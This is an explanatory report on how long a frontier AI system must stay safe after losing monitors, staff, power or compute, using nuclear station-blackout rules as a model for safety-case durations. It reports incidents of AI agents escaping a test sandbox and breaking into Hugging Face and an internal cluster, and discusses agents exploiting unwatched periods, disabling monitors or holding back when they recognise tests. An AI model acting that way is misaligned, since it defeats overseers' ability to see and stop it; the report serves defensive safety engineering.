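# How long must a frontier AI system stay safe after losing human oversight, power or compute? Time limits in safety cases

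## What a safety case is, and why it may need a time limit

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and military equipment. Since 2024, developers and government institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. One question they have to settle is how long such a system would stay safe if it lost the people and programs that monitor it, or the power and computers that it and its monitors depend on.

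### The parts of a safety case

Writers on AI usually take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's entry *Safety Case*, which reproduces the wording of the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56. The definition requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The argument has four parts: a claim about the system, reasoning that leads to the claim, evidence for each step of the reasoning, and the context in which the argument holds.

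Suppose a company wants an AI agent to edit its internal software. The claim is that the agent will do no serious damage to the company's systems. The argument is that the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which it can reach little of value; that a monitoring program checks each of its actions; and that an engineer can halt it when the monitor raises an alarm. The evidence is a record of attempts to break out of the sandbox and a count of how many planted harmful actions the monitor caught. The context specifies the model, the task and the agent's permissions. It also includes the easily forgotten condition that the monitor is running and the engineer is available.

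In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call the claim "objectives" and the context "scope". They put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The claim must also be about an outcome, and following a standard or running the best available tests provides at most evidence for it. The method grew up in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had shaken confidence in fixed design rules. Critics think that a long document can give false comfort, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start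 of development until the system's retirement.

The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. That August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any in existence. Anthropic had already put "affirmative cases" into its draft rules for a future tier of more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case part of one of its mitigation levels. In November AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI's public commitment came later. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's view that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company called full safety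 cases an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

### Arguments that rely on a watcher

Some safety arguments, if true, hold whether or not anyone is monitoring the system. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, rests on an "inability argument" that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In 2024 AISI thought that arguments based on capability tests were enough for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time could not pose them. Such arguments have since become harder to make for cyber-attacks. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

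Two other arguments could in principle hold without human oversight. A developer might show that the system will not use its capabilities to do harm, or that the sandbox will contain it whatever it attempts. In its November account, OpenAI wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) to prevent harm during research. It added that sandboxing alone is not enough, as shown by a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's case therefore depends heavily on monitoring, with layers that "alert us so we can intervene", which assumes that someone at OpenAI is able to respond.

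The procedure that Help Net Security describes shows how much that intervention depends on. Classifiers, small programs that look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity, check every unit of text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams that receive it have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they should pause the activity. An hour may therefore pass between the first sign and the pause even when everything works, which requires computers to run the classifiers, a network to carry the alert, and someone awake to read it.

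*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other industries to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. It found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid safeguard ineffective. It highlighted a 30-minute monitoring delay, which the public record does not show to be either short enough or too long, given how fast an agent acts.

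An argument of this form establishes that the system is safe while it is being monitored, but it does not cover the minutes and hours after monitoring stops. The sandbox and the alignment training remain in place, so the system need not become dangerous at once. A safety case that depends on monitoring is incomplete until the developer has stated how long these remaining safeguards would keep the system safe.

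This time limit differs from the one in Buhl and colleagues' own sketch. Theirs allows for one year of expected improvement in how users prompt and equip the model, plus a margin for further training, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case. That limit is an expiry date for the document, and it applies even if the monitors never fail.

### Four kinds of loss

Overseers and machines can fail separately, and the hazard depends on what is left running.

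An AI system may keep running when its human overseers are absent or its monitors are off. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports the company's acknowledgement that the July incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations for which it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The agents escaped isolation, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This was a gap in coverage rather than an outage, since no working monitor had failed, but the agents were as unobserved as they would have been in an outage. OpenAI's September guidelines, as ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* summarises them, provide that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This covers the absence of staff but not the failure of a monitor, because a failed monitor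 sends no alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which leaves out models already in use.

Monitors can also lose their compute while the AI system keeps its own. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it watches, according to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security. Part of that monitoring is done by AI models that follow up the classifiers' warnings, reviewing an agent's recent conversation and reconstructing suspicious cases. If a developer ran these reviewers in one data centre and the agents in another, a power cut at the first site would leave the agents working at full speed while warnings piled up unread. Engineers could still stop the agents, but they would have no information on whether they should.

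An AI system can stop while a service that depends on it keeps running. OpenAI expects models soon to perform most security work, including defence against other models. If such a model guarded a hospital network and lost its hardware, the network and its attackers would stay online, but the staff who once did the job by hand might have moved on or lost the skill. A safe state is a condition that a system can hold without oversight and without causing unacceptable harm. Being halted with its permissions withdrawn is a good safe state for a coding agent, but not for the model guarding the hospital network, because halting that model exposes the network to attack.

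Finally, everything may stop at once, as when a data centre loses all power. A system that is off takes no harmful actions, so if nothing else depends on it, the main danger is the restart. Agents may come back before their monitors do, or resume a half-finished task with permissions that somebody meant to revoke. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a planned stop, in which OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had not captured. The company restored limited access only after it had added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and given users more control. OpenAI had time to decide what should be in place first, but after a power cut machines may restart in an order nobody chose, unless someone has set it beforehand.

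### Loss of oversight and loss of control

A loss of oversight is a period in which the AI keeps running but no person or working monitor can see or stop it. The term resembles "loss of control", which is much more common in writing on AI risk and has no settled meaning. Carlucci and colleagues found that some researchers use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others apply it to temporary departures from intended behaviour.

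Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, draws 12 concrete scenarios from them, and sorts these by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm once it had begun. It arrives at three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national-level event in the United States. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

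Carlucci and colleagues' own definition of loss of control is the closest to this report's subject because it includes a time limit. They say a company has lost control when its staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. Even so, loss of oversight and loss of control don't always occur together. If the monitor for a well-behaved agent crashes for ten minutes, the company loses oversight, but in most senses of the word it has control again once the monitor is back. And an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond may escape control while they are watching it.

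A loss of oversight also differs from the slow decline of monitoring methods. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways in which present methods could degrade, such as models learning to recognise tests or coming to reason in internal states that humans cannot read. That decline is serious, but unlike an interruption, which starts at a definite time and ends with a repair, it has no clear start or end, so it makes little sense to ask how long a system must stay safe until it is over. Interruptions such as power cuts and server crashes are also ordinary events, and companies can log how long each one lasts. By contrast, Carlucci and colleagues judge that loss of control cannot yet be quantified, partly because no catastrophic case has occurred.

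### Coping time, required duration and restoration time

The coping time is how long a system can actually stay safe after a loss begins. It depends, for example, on what the system can reach, how fast it acts, and whether it enters a safe state by itself. The required duration is how long the system must stay safe according to the safety case. The restoration time is how long it takes to get oversight, power or compute working again, and it varies between losses. All three run from the start of the loss, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

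Write C for the coping time, D for the required duration and R for the restoration time. The safety case then needs two things to be true:

- C ≥ D: the system can hold out for at least as long as the safety case requires.
- P(R ≤ D) ≥ 1 − ε: the required duration covers nearly all plausible restoration times, where ε is the small share of losses that the developer or regulator is prepared to leave uncovered.

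If both hold, the chance that a given loss outlasts the system's ability to cope is at most ε. Neither is much use alone. For example, a system that copes for four hours meets a four-hour requirement, but that isn't enough if repairs often take six.

The word "nearly" matters because most restoration times tend to be short, with a few very long ones. In an invented record of 50 monitoring outages, 45 lasted 20 minutes, four lasted two hours and one lasted nine hours. The average is about 38 minutes, but a required duration of 38 minutes would leave one outage in ten uncovered. Two hours would cover 49 of the 50, and nine hours would cover them all, though a future outage could last longer.

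The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much time a developer might have. OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its improved monitors running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real event. If those monitors had been in place but had failed at the moment of escape, a four-hour repair would have left more than a day to catch the agents, while a three-day repair would have come too late. These figures come from one incident and from OpenAI's own reconstruction, which Diario TI notes has no published independent validation. A developer that counted damage to its own systems as unacceptable would have had less time, because the agents were already moving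 through OpenAI's research environment before they reached anyone else's.

The best-developed model for choosing such a duration is nuclear regulation's station blackout rule, which requires a plant to withstand losing both its outside AC power and its on-site emergency AC power for a specified time.

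## How a safety case states a duration

The claim "The agent will stay safe for four hours without oversight" doesn't specify which kind of loss it covers, when the four hours begin, what counts as unsafe or how often the agent may fail. Two engineers could therefore study the same outage and disagree about whether the claim had held.

A safety case holds only in its stated context, and an outage changes that context. Evidence that a developer gathered while the monitor was running is a poor guide to the system's safety while the monitor is down, so the safety case needs a separate claim for that period.

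### What the claim has to specify

The developer first has to specify what has been lost. "Loss of monitoring" might mean that the classifiers have crashed, that the network no longer carries their alerts, or that the engineer on call is asleep. A drill that switches off the classifiers doesn't test the other two. The developer also has to state which causes the claim covers, because a model might be able to disable the monitor itself, at a time that gives it an advantage. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could rule out neither its ability to cause a catastrophe nor its ability to undermine its own monitoring. If the claim leaves out causes, the developer can excuse any bad result afterwards by saying it meant only accidents.

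A time limit should start no later than the loss itself, and the last action that the monitor checked is a safer starting point. Suppose a monitor fails at 02:00 and an engineer notices at 05:00. Four hours counted from discovery runs until 09:00, seven hours after the failure. If discovery took less time or more, the same claim might cover five hours or twelve. Counting from the last checked action also covers any delay in the monitor's reviews. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing their internal coding agents only after a session had ended. At OpenAI the review came about 30 minutes later, and a risk score could arrive after colleagues had already merged the agent's code. If such a monitor crashes at noon, the agent's work since about 11:30 is unchecked.

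The claim should also state which model was running when the loss occurred, with what permissions, on what task and in how many copies. An agent halfway through moving a customer database is more dangerous to leave unwatched than one correcting spelling mistakes. These conditions change over time. Help Net Security describes permission exceptions accumulating, and new models going live while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. A drill in January on an agent with 20 permissions proves little about the same agent in June with 60, so readers can't tell which drills support the claim unless it specifies the conditions.

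A safety case has to define "safe" by listing the outcomes it excludes. Two OpenAI documents set very different thresholds for harm. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An outage that caused $5 billion of damage would exceed the second threshold but fall well short of the first. Neither threshold is much use for an internal coding agent, which could break into another company's servers without coming near either figure. For a claim about a few hours, the excluded outcomes should be events that an engineer can look up in a log the next morning, such as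 data leaving the sandbox.

The duration needs a number and a rule for counting interruptions that come close together. If a monitor fails for two hours, recovers for ten minutes and fails for another two hours, the developer might count two short losses or one long one. Counting them as one makes more sense unless someone used the ten minutes to check what the agent had done. Claims about AI systems often cover a period without giving its length. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training a model by having it argue against a copy of itself. One of its four key claims is that the system will not become significantly less honest during deployment, but deployment could last a week or several years. The developer is supposed to maintain that honesty by continuing to train the model while it is in use. An outage that stopped this training would remove the support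 for the claim, and none of the four claims specifies how long the model would stay honest without it.

A tolerated probability is necessary because no number of successful drills can prove that harm will never happen. Without a stated probability, reviewers could disagree about whether one failure in 500 drills refutes the claim. The developer must also choose whether to state the probability per loss or per year. If one loss in 100 leads to failure and the monitor goes down once a month, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%.

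Finally, the period should end when oversight is back and staff have reviewed the backlog, or when the system has reached a safe state that it can hold for as long as necessary. Restoring the monitor isn't enough, because code that the agent wrote in the first hour of an outage may do its damage three weeks later. The review depends on good records. In its September guidelines on training, OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of what agents do, for example in storage that allows each record to be written only once, The Indian Express reports. ITHome adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data it generated. Reviewers also need better evidence than the agent's own account of its work, which tends to draw them towards agreeing with it.

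### A claim for an imaginary coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its internal software and has a program that checks each of the agent's actions. A full claim might read:

> If the monitoring program stops checking the coding agent's actions, it will be working again within four hours of the last action it checked, and staff will have reviewed everything the agent did in the gap within the same four hours. This will hold in at least 99 of 100 stoppages, whatever the cause, including something the agent did. Until the program is working and the review is finished, no unreviewed code will reach a live system, no company data or model weights will leave the sandbox, and no agent will gain a new permission. The claim applies to the approved model with its standard permissions, in at most 200 sessions at once.

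All the numbers are invented. The claim is still too large to test as a whole, because a company can't stage hundreds of realistic outages to see whether disasters follow. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, has developers first ask how each part of a system could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then how the parts could do so together. For the coding agent, this gives four sub-claims about separate steps and a fifth about what could defeat several of them at once.

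**The company detects the loss within one minute.** The evidence would be drills in which engineers disable the monitor without warning, including in ways that are hard to notice, such as leaving it running but making it approve everything. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These times are useful evidence of how fast the company catches a misbehaving model when its monitors are working, but they don't show how soon anyone would notice that a monitor had failed.

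**The agent reaches a safe state within five minutes.** The agent is in a safe state here once all sessions have stopped and it has lost its permissions. Engineers can measure how long this takes, provided they do so under full load and in the middle of real tasks. They also need evidence that five minutes is shorter than the time to harm.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a figure of this kind. It describes a central service, announced in November 2026, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identity number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Raj describes no similar rule for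 a monitor that fails while Control Room keeps working, and in that case someone or something would still have to give the order to stop. Stopping the model's output also does not stop a program that the agent has already launched.

**The safe state holds for the rest of the four hours.** Scheduled jobs may restart sessions or reissue passwords, and engineers with a deadline may try to switch the agent back on. The developer needs a list of every person and process able to restart the agent, and trials that last longer than four hours. It must also confirm that everything has stopped. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, which a halt through that system would miss. Developers can also gather evidence from attempts to break out, as OpenAI does when it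 sets teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A model may hold back if it recognises such an exercise as a test, which is one reason the September guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

**Restoration comes within four hours.** Outage records can show how long repairs take, but the claim also covers the review, which may take longer than the repair. Suppose each of the 200 sessions makes one change every ten minutes and a reviewer needs two minutes per change. If the monitor works in real time and the agent halts five minutes after the loss, there are about 100 changes to review, and six people can finish in a little over half an hour. If the monitor was already running 30 minutes behind, there are about 700 changes, and the same six people need almost four hours.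 Since 35 minutes have already passed, they miss the deadline even if the monitor is restored immediately. Reviewers may also be hard to find. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic were reviewing roughly thirty monitoring summaries a week.

**No shared cause makes these steps fail together.** The company may have both an automatic halt and an engineer who can halt the agent by hand. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000. If both depend on the same login service, and that service is down in one loss out of 200, both fail in at least one loss out of 200. The evidence would be a map of what each safeguard depends on, together with drills that disable the shared parts.

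The developer can then divide up the tolerated probability. It might allow one failure in 1,000 losses for each of the first three steps, five in 1,000 for restoration and two in 1,000 for shared causes. These add up to ten in 1,000, which is the claim's limit of one in 100. Adding is cautious because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

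Some of these figures are much easier to support than others. To be 95% confident that an automatic halt fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 drills in a row without a failure, which software could run in a few weeks. To be as confident in the restoration figure, it needs about 600 outages in a row without a late repair, which would take fifty years at one outage a month. A developer that can't wait that long has to calculate the figure from other records or accept a weaker claim.

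Even 3,000 clean drills need an argument connecting them to the safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise a published AI template that uses test evidence to support a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attack, with no reasoning in between. For the coding agent, that reasoning would have to explain why a planned drill resembles a real loss, in which the agent may be in the middle of a task and half the network may be down.

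### The periods that developers and laws set now

A required duration of this kind is hard to find in developers' publications. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The failure of a monitor is surely such a condition, so this documentation would be an obvious place to state a duration. Yet the framework's sections on risk assessment, mitigation and incident response set no time for which a model must stay safe after a monitor fails.

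The company may have more detail internally. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, but does not describe what these cases contain. According to ITHome, the September guidelines require several senior managers to review each safety case for a training run, and each manager should be able to veto the run. A manager could refuse to approve a case that relied on monitoring but set no limit on how long monitoring could be lost.

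The periods that developers and lawmakers do set answer other questions.

| Source of the period | Length | When the clock starts | What must happen in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert target | 30 minutes | A concern surfaces | Staff receive an alert |
| OpenAI's Control Room | 35 seconds | Someone, or a monitor, decides to intervene | The model's output stops |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer identifies a safety incident | The developer reports it |
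| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer reports it |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer learns that its model was involved | The developer makes a first report |

The three legal deadlines set how soon a company must report an incident to the authorities after discovering it, not how long a system must stay safe. A monitor could be down for a month without anyone noticing, and the company could still meet every deadline by reporting promptly once it discovered the damage. OpenAI's two periods are closer to what a time-limited claim requires, because a developer could use them as evidence that the agent reaches a safe state in time. But they too begin with a concern or a decision, and a failed monitor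 can't trigger either.

SB 53 also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to file quarterly summaries. Without any change in the law, a company could report a required duration in those summaries, along with the number of losses of oversight, power or compute that had lasted longer.

### Do safety-case methods transfer to AI?

Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues, whose papers did much to bring safety cases to frontier AI, both appealed to the method's use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that this appeal works only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name, and they think too few methods have been adopted. Their main complaint is about timing. Clymer and colleagues argue for safety over a "deployment window", which leads developers to test a finished model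 and call it safe if they find nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but they trust an engine largely because of the decisions they made while designing it.

That criticism applies fairly strongly to outages. A system's design determines whether an agent can stop cleanly mid-task and whether its permissions lapse unless someone renews them. A company that first considers these questions a week before release may find that its system's coping time is a few minutes.

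Feakins, Habli and Morgan also name tools that AI developers could adopt from other industries with little change. One is a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. Another is a named risk owner, who must either accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it. They compare AI companies' capability tiers with safety integrity levels, the grades that engineers in other industries assign to a safeguard according to how much it must reduce a risk. They suggest that AI would benefit from equivalent standards. They list the lack of agreed requirements as one of the greatest difficulties, since in other fields established regulations and standards lead to specific requirements for each system. A required duration would be one such requirement, and at present an AI developer that wants one has to set its own.

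OpenAI, however, says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The next model may do things that nobody tested for in the last one, whereas a backup generator will behave much the same next year as it did this year. Feakins, Habli and Morgan themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as frontier models.

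Another danger, raised in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, is that researchers who set out to build an argument for safety will reason their way to the answer they want. In the same discussion, Clymer expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, for instance about faults too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. Misbehaviour during an outage could easily be such a fault, since ordinary evaluations may contain no outages.

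The greatest difference is that an AI system, unlike a pump, might take advantage of the loss. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent would use an unwatched period to do harm, and that such an agent would succeed half the time before the halt took effect. The chance of harm per loss is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is more than the sample claim allows for all causes of harm combined. A hundred uneventful outages would not lower the 5% estimate by much, because such an agent might be waiting for a better opportunity.

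The developer can do more to reduce the agent's chance of success. If a faster halt cut that chance from one in two to one in ten, the chance of harm per loss would fall to 0.5%. The older industries' methods should work reasonably well for detecting a failed monitor, cutting off permissions and repairing a server, which are ordinary engineering problems. Those methods are much less useful for predicting what the agent will do before it stops, so the sample claim is most credible if the agent has very little time to act.

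## How nuclear regulators set a blackout duration

Since 1988, American regulators have required nuclear plant owners to state how long each plant could survive without AC power, and to justify that figure. The regulators published a method for choosing the duration, checked its results about a decade later, and had to rethink it after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

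Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For days after a shutdown, it can boil away the cooling water and melt the fuel unless something removes it.

Much of the equipment that removes heat from the fuel runs on alternating current (AC). A plant normally draws this from its own generator or the grid, and if both fail, on-site emergency diesel generators start. In a station blackout, the outside supply and the emergency generators have both failed. The plant still has batteries, and usually some pumps that run on steam or have their own diesel engines. With these it can cool the fuel until the batteries run down or the water runs out.

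The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem before any blackout had caused a disaster. According to *Item A-44*, the NRC's summary of the issue, diesel generators had repeatedly failed to start and run, and a number of plants had lost all outside power. The emergency generators had nearly always worked when needed. In a few cases all AC power failed, but it came back before any serious harm occurred. A 1975 study of two plants had found that a blackout could be an important part of the total accident risk at one of them. The NRC had a record of partial failures and a calculation of what they might lead to, which is roughly what an AI developer could assemble today.

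The rule that followed, 10 CFR 50.63, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Loss of all alternating current power*. It covers reactors cooled by ordinary water. Each must be able to "withstand for a specified duration and recover from a station blackout". Throughout that time the core must stay cool, and the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, must remain sound. The rule gives no number of hours. It requires the owner to base the duration on four factors:

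- the redundancy of the emergency power sources on the site;
- the reliability of those sources;
- how often the plant can expect to lose outside power;
- the probable time needed to restore outside power.

Only the last factor concerns how long a blackout lasts. The other three determine how often one happens, and a simplified formula shows why that matters. Suppose a plant loses outside power f times a year, and its emergency power fails in a fraction q of those losses. If R is the restoration time and D the required duration, the chance per year of a blackout that outlasts D is roughly

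f × q × P(R > D).

An owner can reduce this risk with better generators, a steadier grid connection, faster repairs or a longer D. The earlier condition, P(R ≤ D) ≥ 1 − ε, limits the share of losses that last longer than D. The nuclear approach allows a larger share at plants where blackouts are rarer.

### From four factors to a number of hours

Regulatory Guide 1.155, the NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988), describes a method owners can use to determine a duration from the four factors. Owners may propose a different duration if they can justify it, including with a cost-benefit analysis.

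The owner first compares the number of emergency power sources, usually diesel generators, with the number needed to remove decay heat, which places the plant in one of four groups. Group A plants need one source out of three or four, and group B plants need two out of four or five. A typical group C plant has two generators of its own and needs one. Group D has the least spare capacity and includes plants that need two out of three or three out of four. If each generator fails once in 20 attempts and the failures are unrelated, emergency power fails once in 8,000 attempts at a plant that needs one of three generators, once in 400 at a plant that needs one of two, and about once in 140 at a plant that needs two of three.

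The owner next assesses the reliability of the generators by working out how often each one succeeded in its last 20, 50 and 100 demands, then averaging the results across the reactor's generators. The generators need to pass any one of these tests: an average above 0.90 over the last 20 demands, above 0.94 over the last 50, or above 0.95 over the last 100. If they pass, the owner of a plant in groups A to C may choose a target reliability of either 0.95 or 0.975. If they fail all three, the owner must use 0.95, and must give further justification if the average over the last 20 demands is below 0.90. Group D plants must use a target of 0.975, and if their generators fail all three tests, the plant's blackout duration rises to the next level, from 4 hours to 8 or from 8 to 16.

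These tests are fairly lenient. A plant with two generators that each fail one time in ten would still pass the 20-demand test by luck about 42% of the time, and the owner could then choose the 0.975 target. Much therefore depended on whether plants met their targets afterwards, and the NRC required a reliability programme to make sure they did.

The owner then classifies the site. A site belongs in group P3, the worst, if it expects grid failures to cut all its outside power at least once in 20 years, unless it can get power from another reliable source within about half an hour. Otherwise the group depends on how independent the outside power lines are, how often severe and extremely severe weather strikes, and whether the plant can restore outside power within two hours after a severe storm. For severe weather the guide provides an equation:

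f = 0.00013h₁ + bh₂ + 0.012h₃ + ch₄

Here f is the expected number of times per year that severe weather cuts off outside power, h₁ is the annual snowfall in inches, h₂ is the yearly number of strong tornadoes per square mile, h₃ is the number of storms with winds of 75 to 124 miles per hour, and h₄ is the number of hurricanes. The value of b is 12.5 if the power lines leave the plant in different directions and 72.3 if they all follow one route. The value of c is 0.78 if salt spray could disable the switchyard, where the lines meet the plant, and zero if it couldn't.

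A snowless coastal site might have a storm every two years, a hurricane every ten, 0.0001 strong tornadoes per square mile a year, and power lines that leave in different directions. If its switchyard is exposed to salt spray, f is about 0.085, or one loss every 12 years. Otherwise, f is about 0.007, or one loss every 138 years. Almost all the risk at the exposed site therefore comes from salt spray reaching the switchyard, which the owner could address.

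The last step is to look up the duration, in hours, for the plant's combination of groups.

| Emergency power group and generator reliability | Site group P1 | Site group P2 | Site group P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A at 0.975 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Group A at 0.95 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Group B at 0.975 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Group B at 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Group C at 0.975 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Group C at 0.95 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
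| Group D at 0.975 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the coastal plant has the exposed switchyard, needs only one of its two generators, and has no way to restore outside power within two hours of a storm. It falls into groups P3 and C. At a generator reliability of 0.95, it must withstand a 16-hour blackout, the longest period in the table. If the owner commits to 0.975, the requirement drops to 8 hours.

The better generators make the plant less likely to need the grid, but they don't bring the grid back sooner. When each generator fails once in 40 attempts instead of once in 20, both fail together once in 1,600 attempts instead of once in 400, again assuming the failures are unrelated. Blackouts become a quarter as frequent, so the regulator can accept a larger share of them lasting longer than the plant can cope.

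The owner could also acquire the equipment and procedures to restore outside power within two hours of a severe storm. This would move the plant to group P2, provided that the strongest storms and grid failures were rare enough there. The requirement would then be 8 hours at a reliability of 0.95 and 4 hours at 0.975. The requirement for the same reactor can thus range from 4 to 16 hours, depending on its generators and its arrangements for restoring outside power.

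### Showing that the plant can last that long

The table gives the required duration. The owner must show in a separate coping analysis that the plant can cope for at least that long.

The analysis assumes that the reactor has been running at full power for at least 100 days when the blackout begins. By then the fuel contains a large amount of decaying fission products, so the plant has a lot of heat to remove. The owner works out how long the batteries will last, how much water is in the tank that supplies the emergency pumps, and whether there is enough compressed air. The supply that runs out first sets the limit. For example, a plant that needs both battery power and water, and has five hours of one and nine hours of the other, can cope for five hours.

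A blackout also has effects that are easier to overlook. Water can leak through the seals of the main coolant pumps. Ventilation stops and rooms heat up, so the owner has to check that the equipment in them will still work and that people can still enter. Operators must be able to close the containment isolation valves, and check whether they are closed, without using the failed power supplies.

Operators can also extend the coping time, for example by switching off nonessential equipment (load shedding) when the batteries are the limit. The NRC lets an owner count the hours gained only if the staff can demonstrably carry out the task in time and the steps are in the plant's emergency procedures. Equipment needed in the first eight hours should generally be on the site already. For anything kept elsewhere, the owner has to consider whether it could arrive in weather that brings down power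 lines.

A plant that falls well short may need more batteries, a separate charger or another source of water. The owner can also install an alternate AC source, such as a gas turbine or an extra diesel generator. This source must be ready within an hour, and the owner must show that the plant can cope until then. If a test shows that the source can supply the essential equipment within 10 minutes of the start of the blackout, the owner doesn't have to do a coping analysis.

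This exemption makes sense only if the alternate source is separate from the supplies that have failed. The NRC therefore advises owners to keep it disconnected in normal operation and to test it regularly. It should work at least 95% of the time, and no single component failure or weather event should disable it along with the other supplies.

### What the rule changed

*Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (NUREG-1776) compares what the NRC expected of the rule with what happened. The agency finished the review in 2000 and published it in 2003. All 108 plants had chosen a coping capability of either 4 or 8 hours, so none were at either extreme of the table. The staff had expected 39 plants to modify their equipment, but 72 did.

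The average estimated frequency of core damage from blackouts fell from about one accident in 24,000 years of reactor operation to one in 100,000, slightly better than the staff had predicted. The risk models behind these estimates had weaknesses. The owners of eight plants may have underestimated the frequency of outside power failures by factors of 2 to 39.

The rule cost about $237 million, almost four times the expected $61.5 million. Most of the excess came from 19 additional power supplies that NRC staff hadn't anticipated. These also let owners do more maintenance while their reactors were running, a benefit the NRC valued at about $50 million. Even after subtracting that benefit from the cost, the radiation exposure prevented per dollar was less than half the best estimate, though within the expected range. The NRC judged the cost reasonable.

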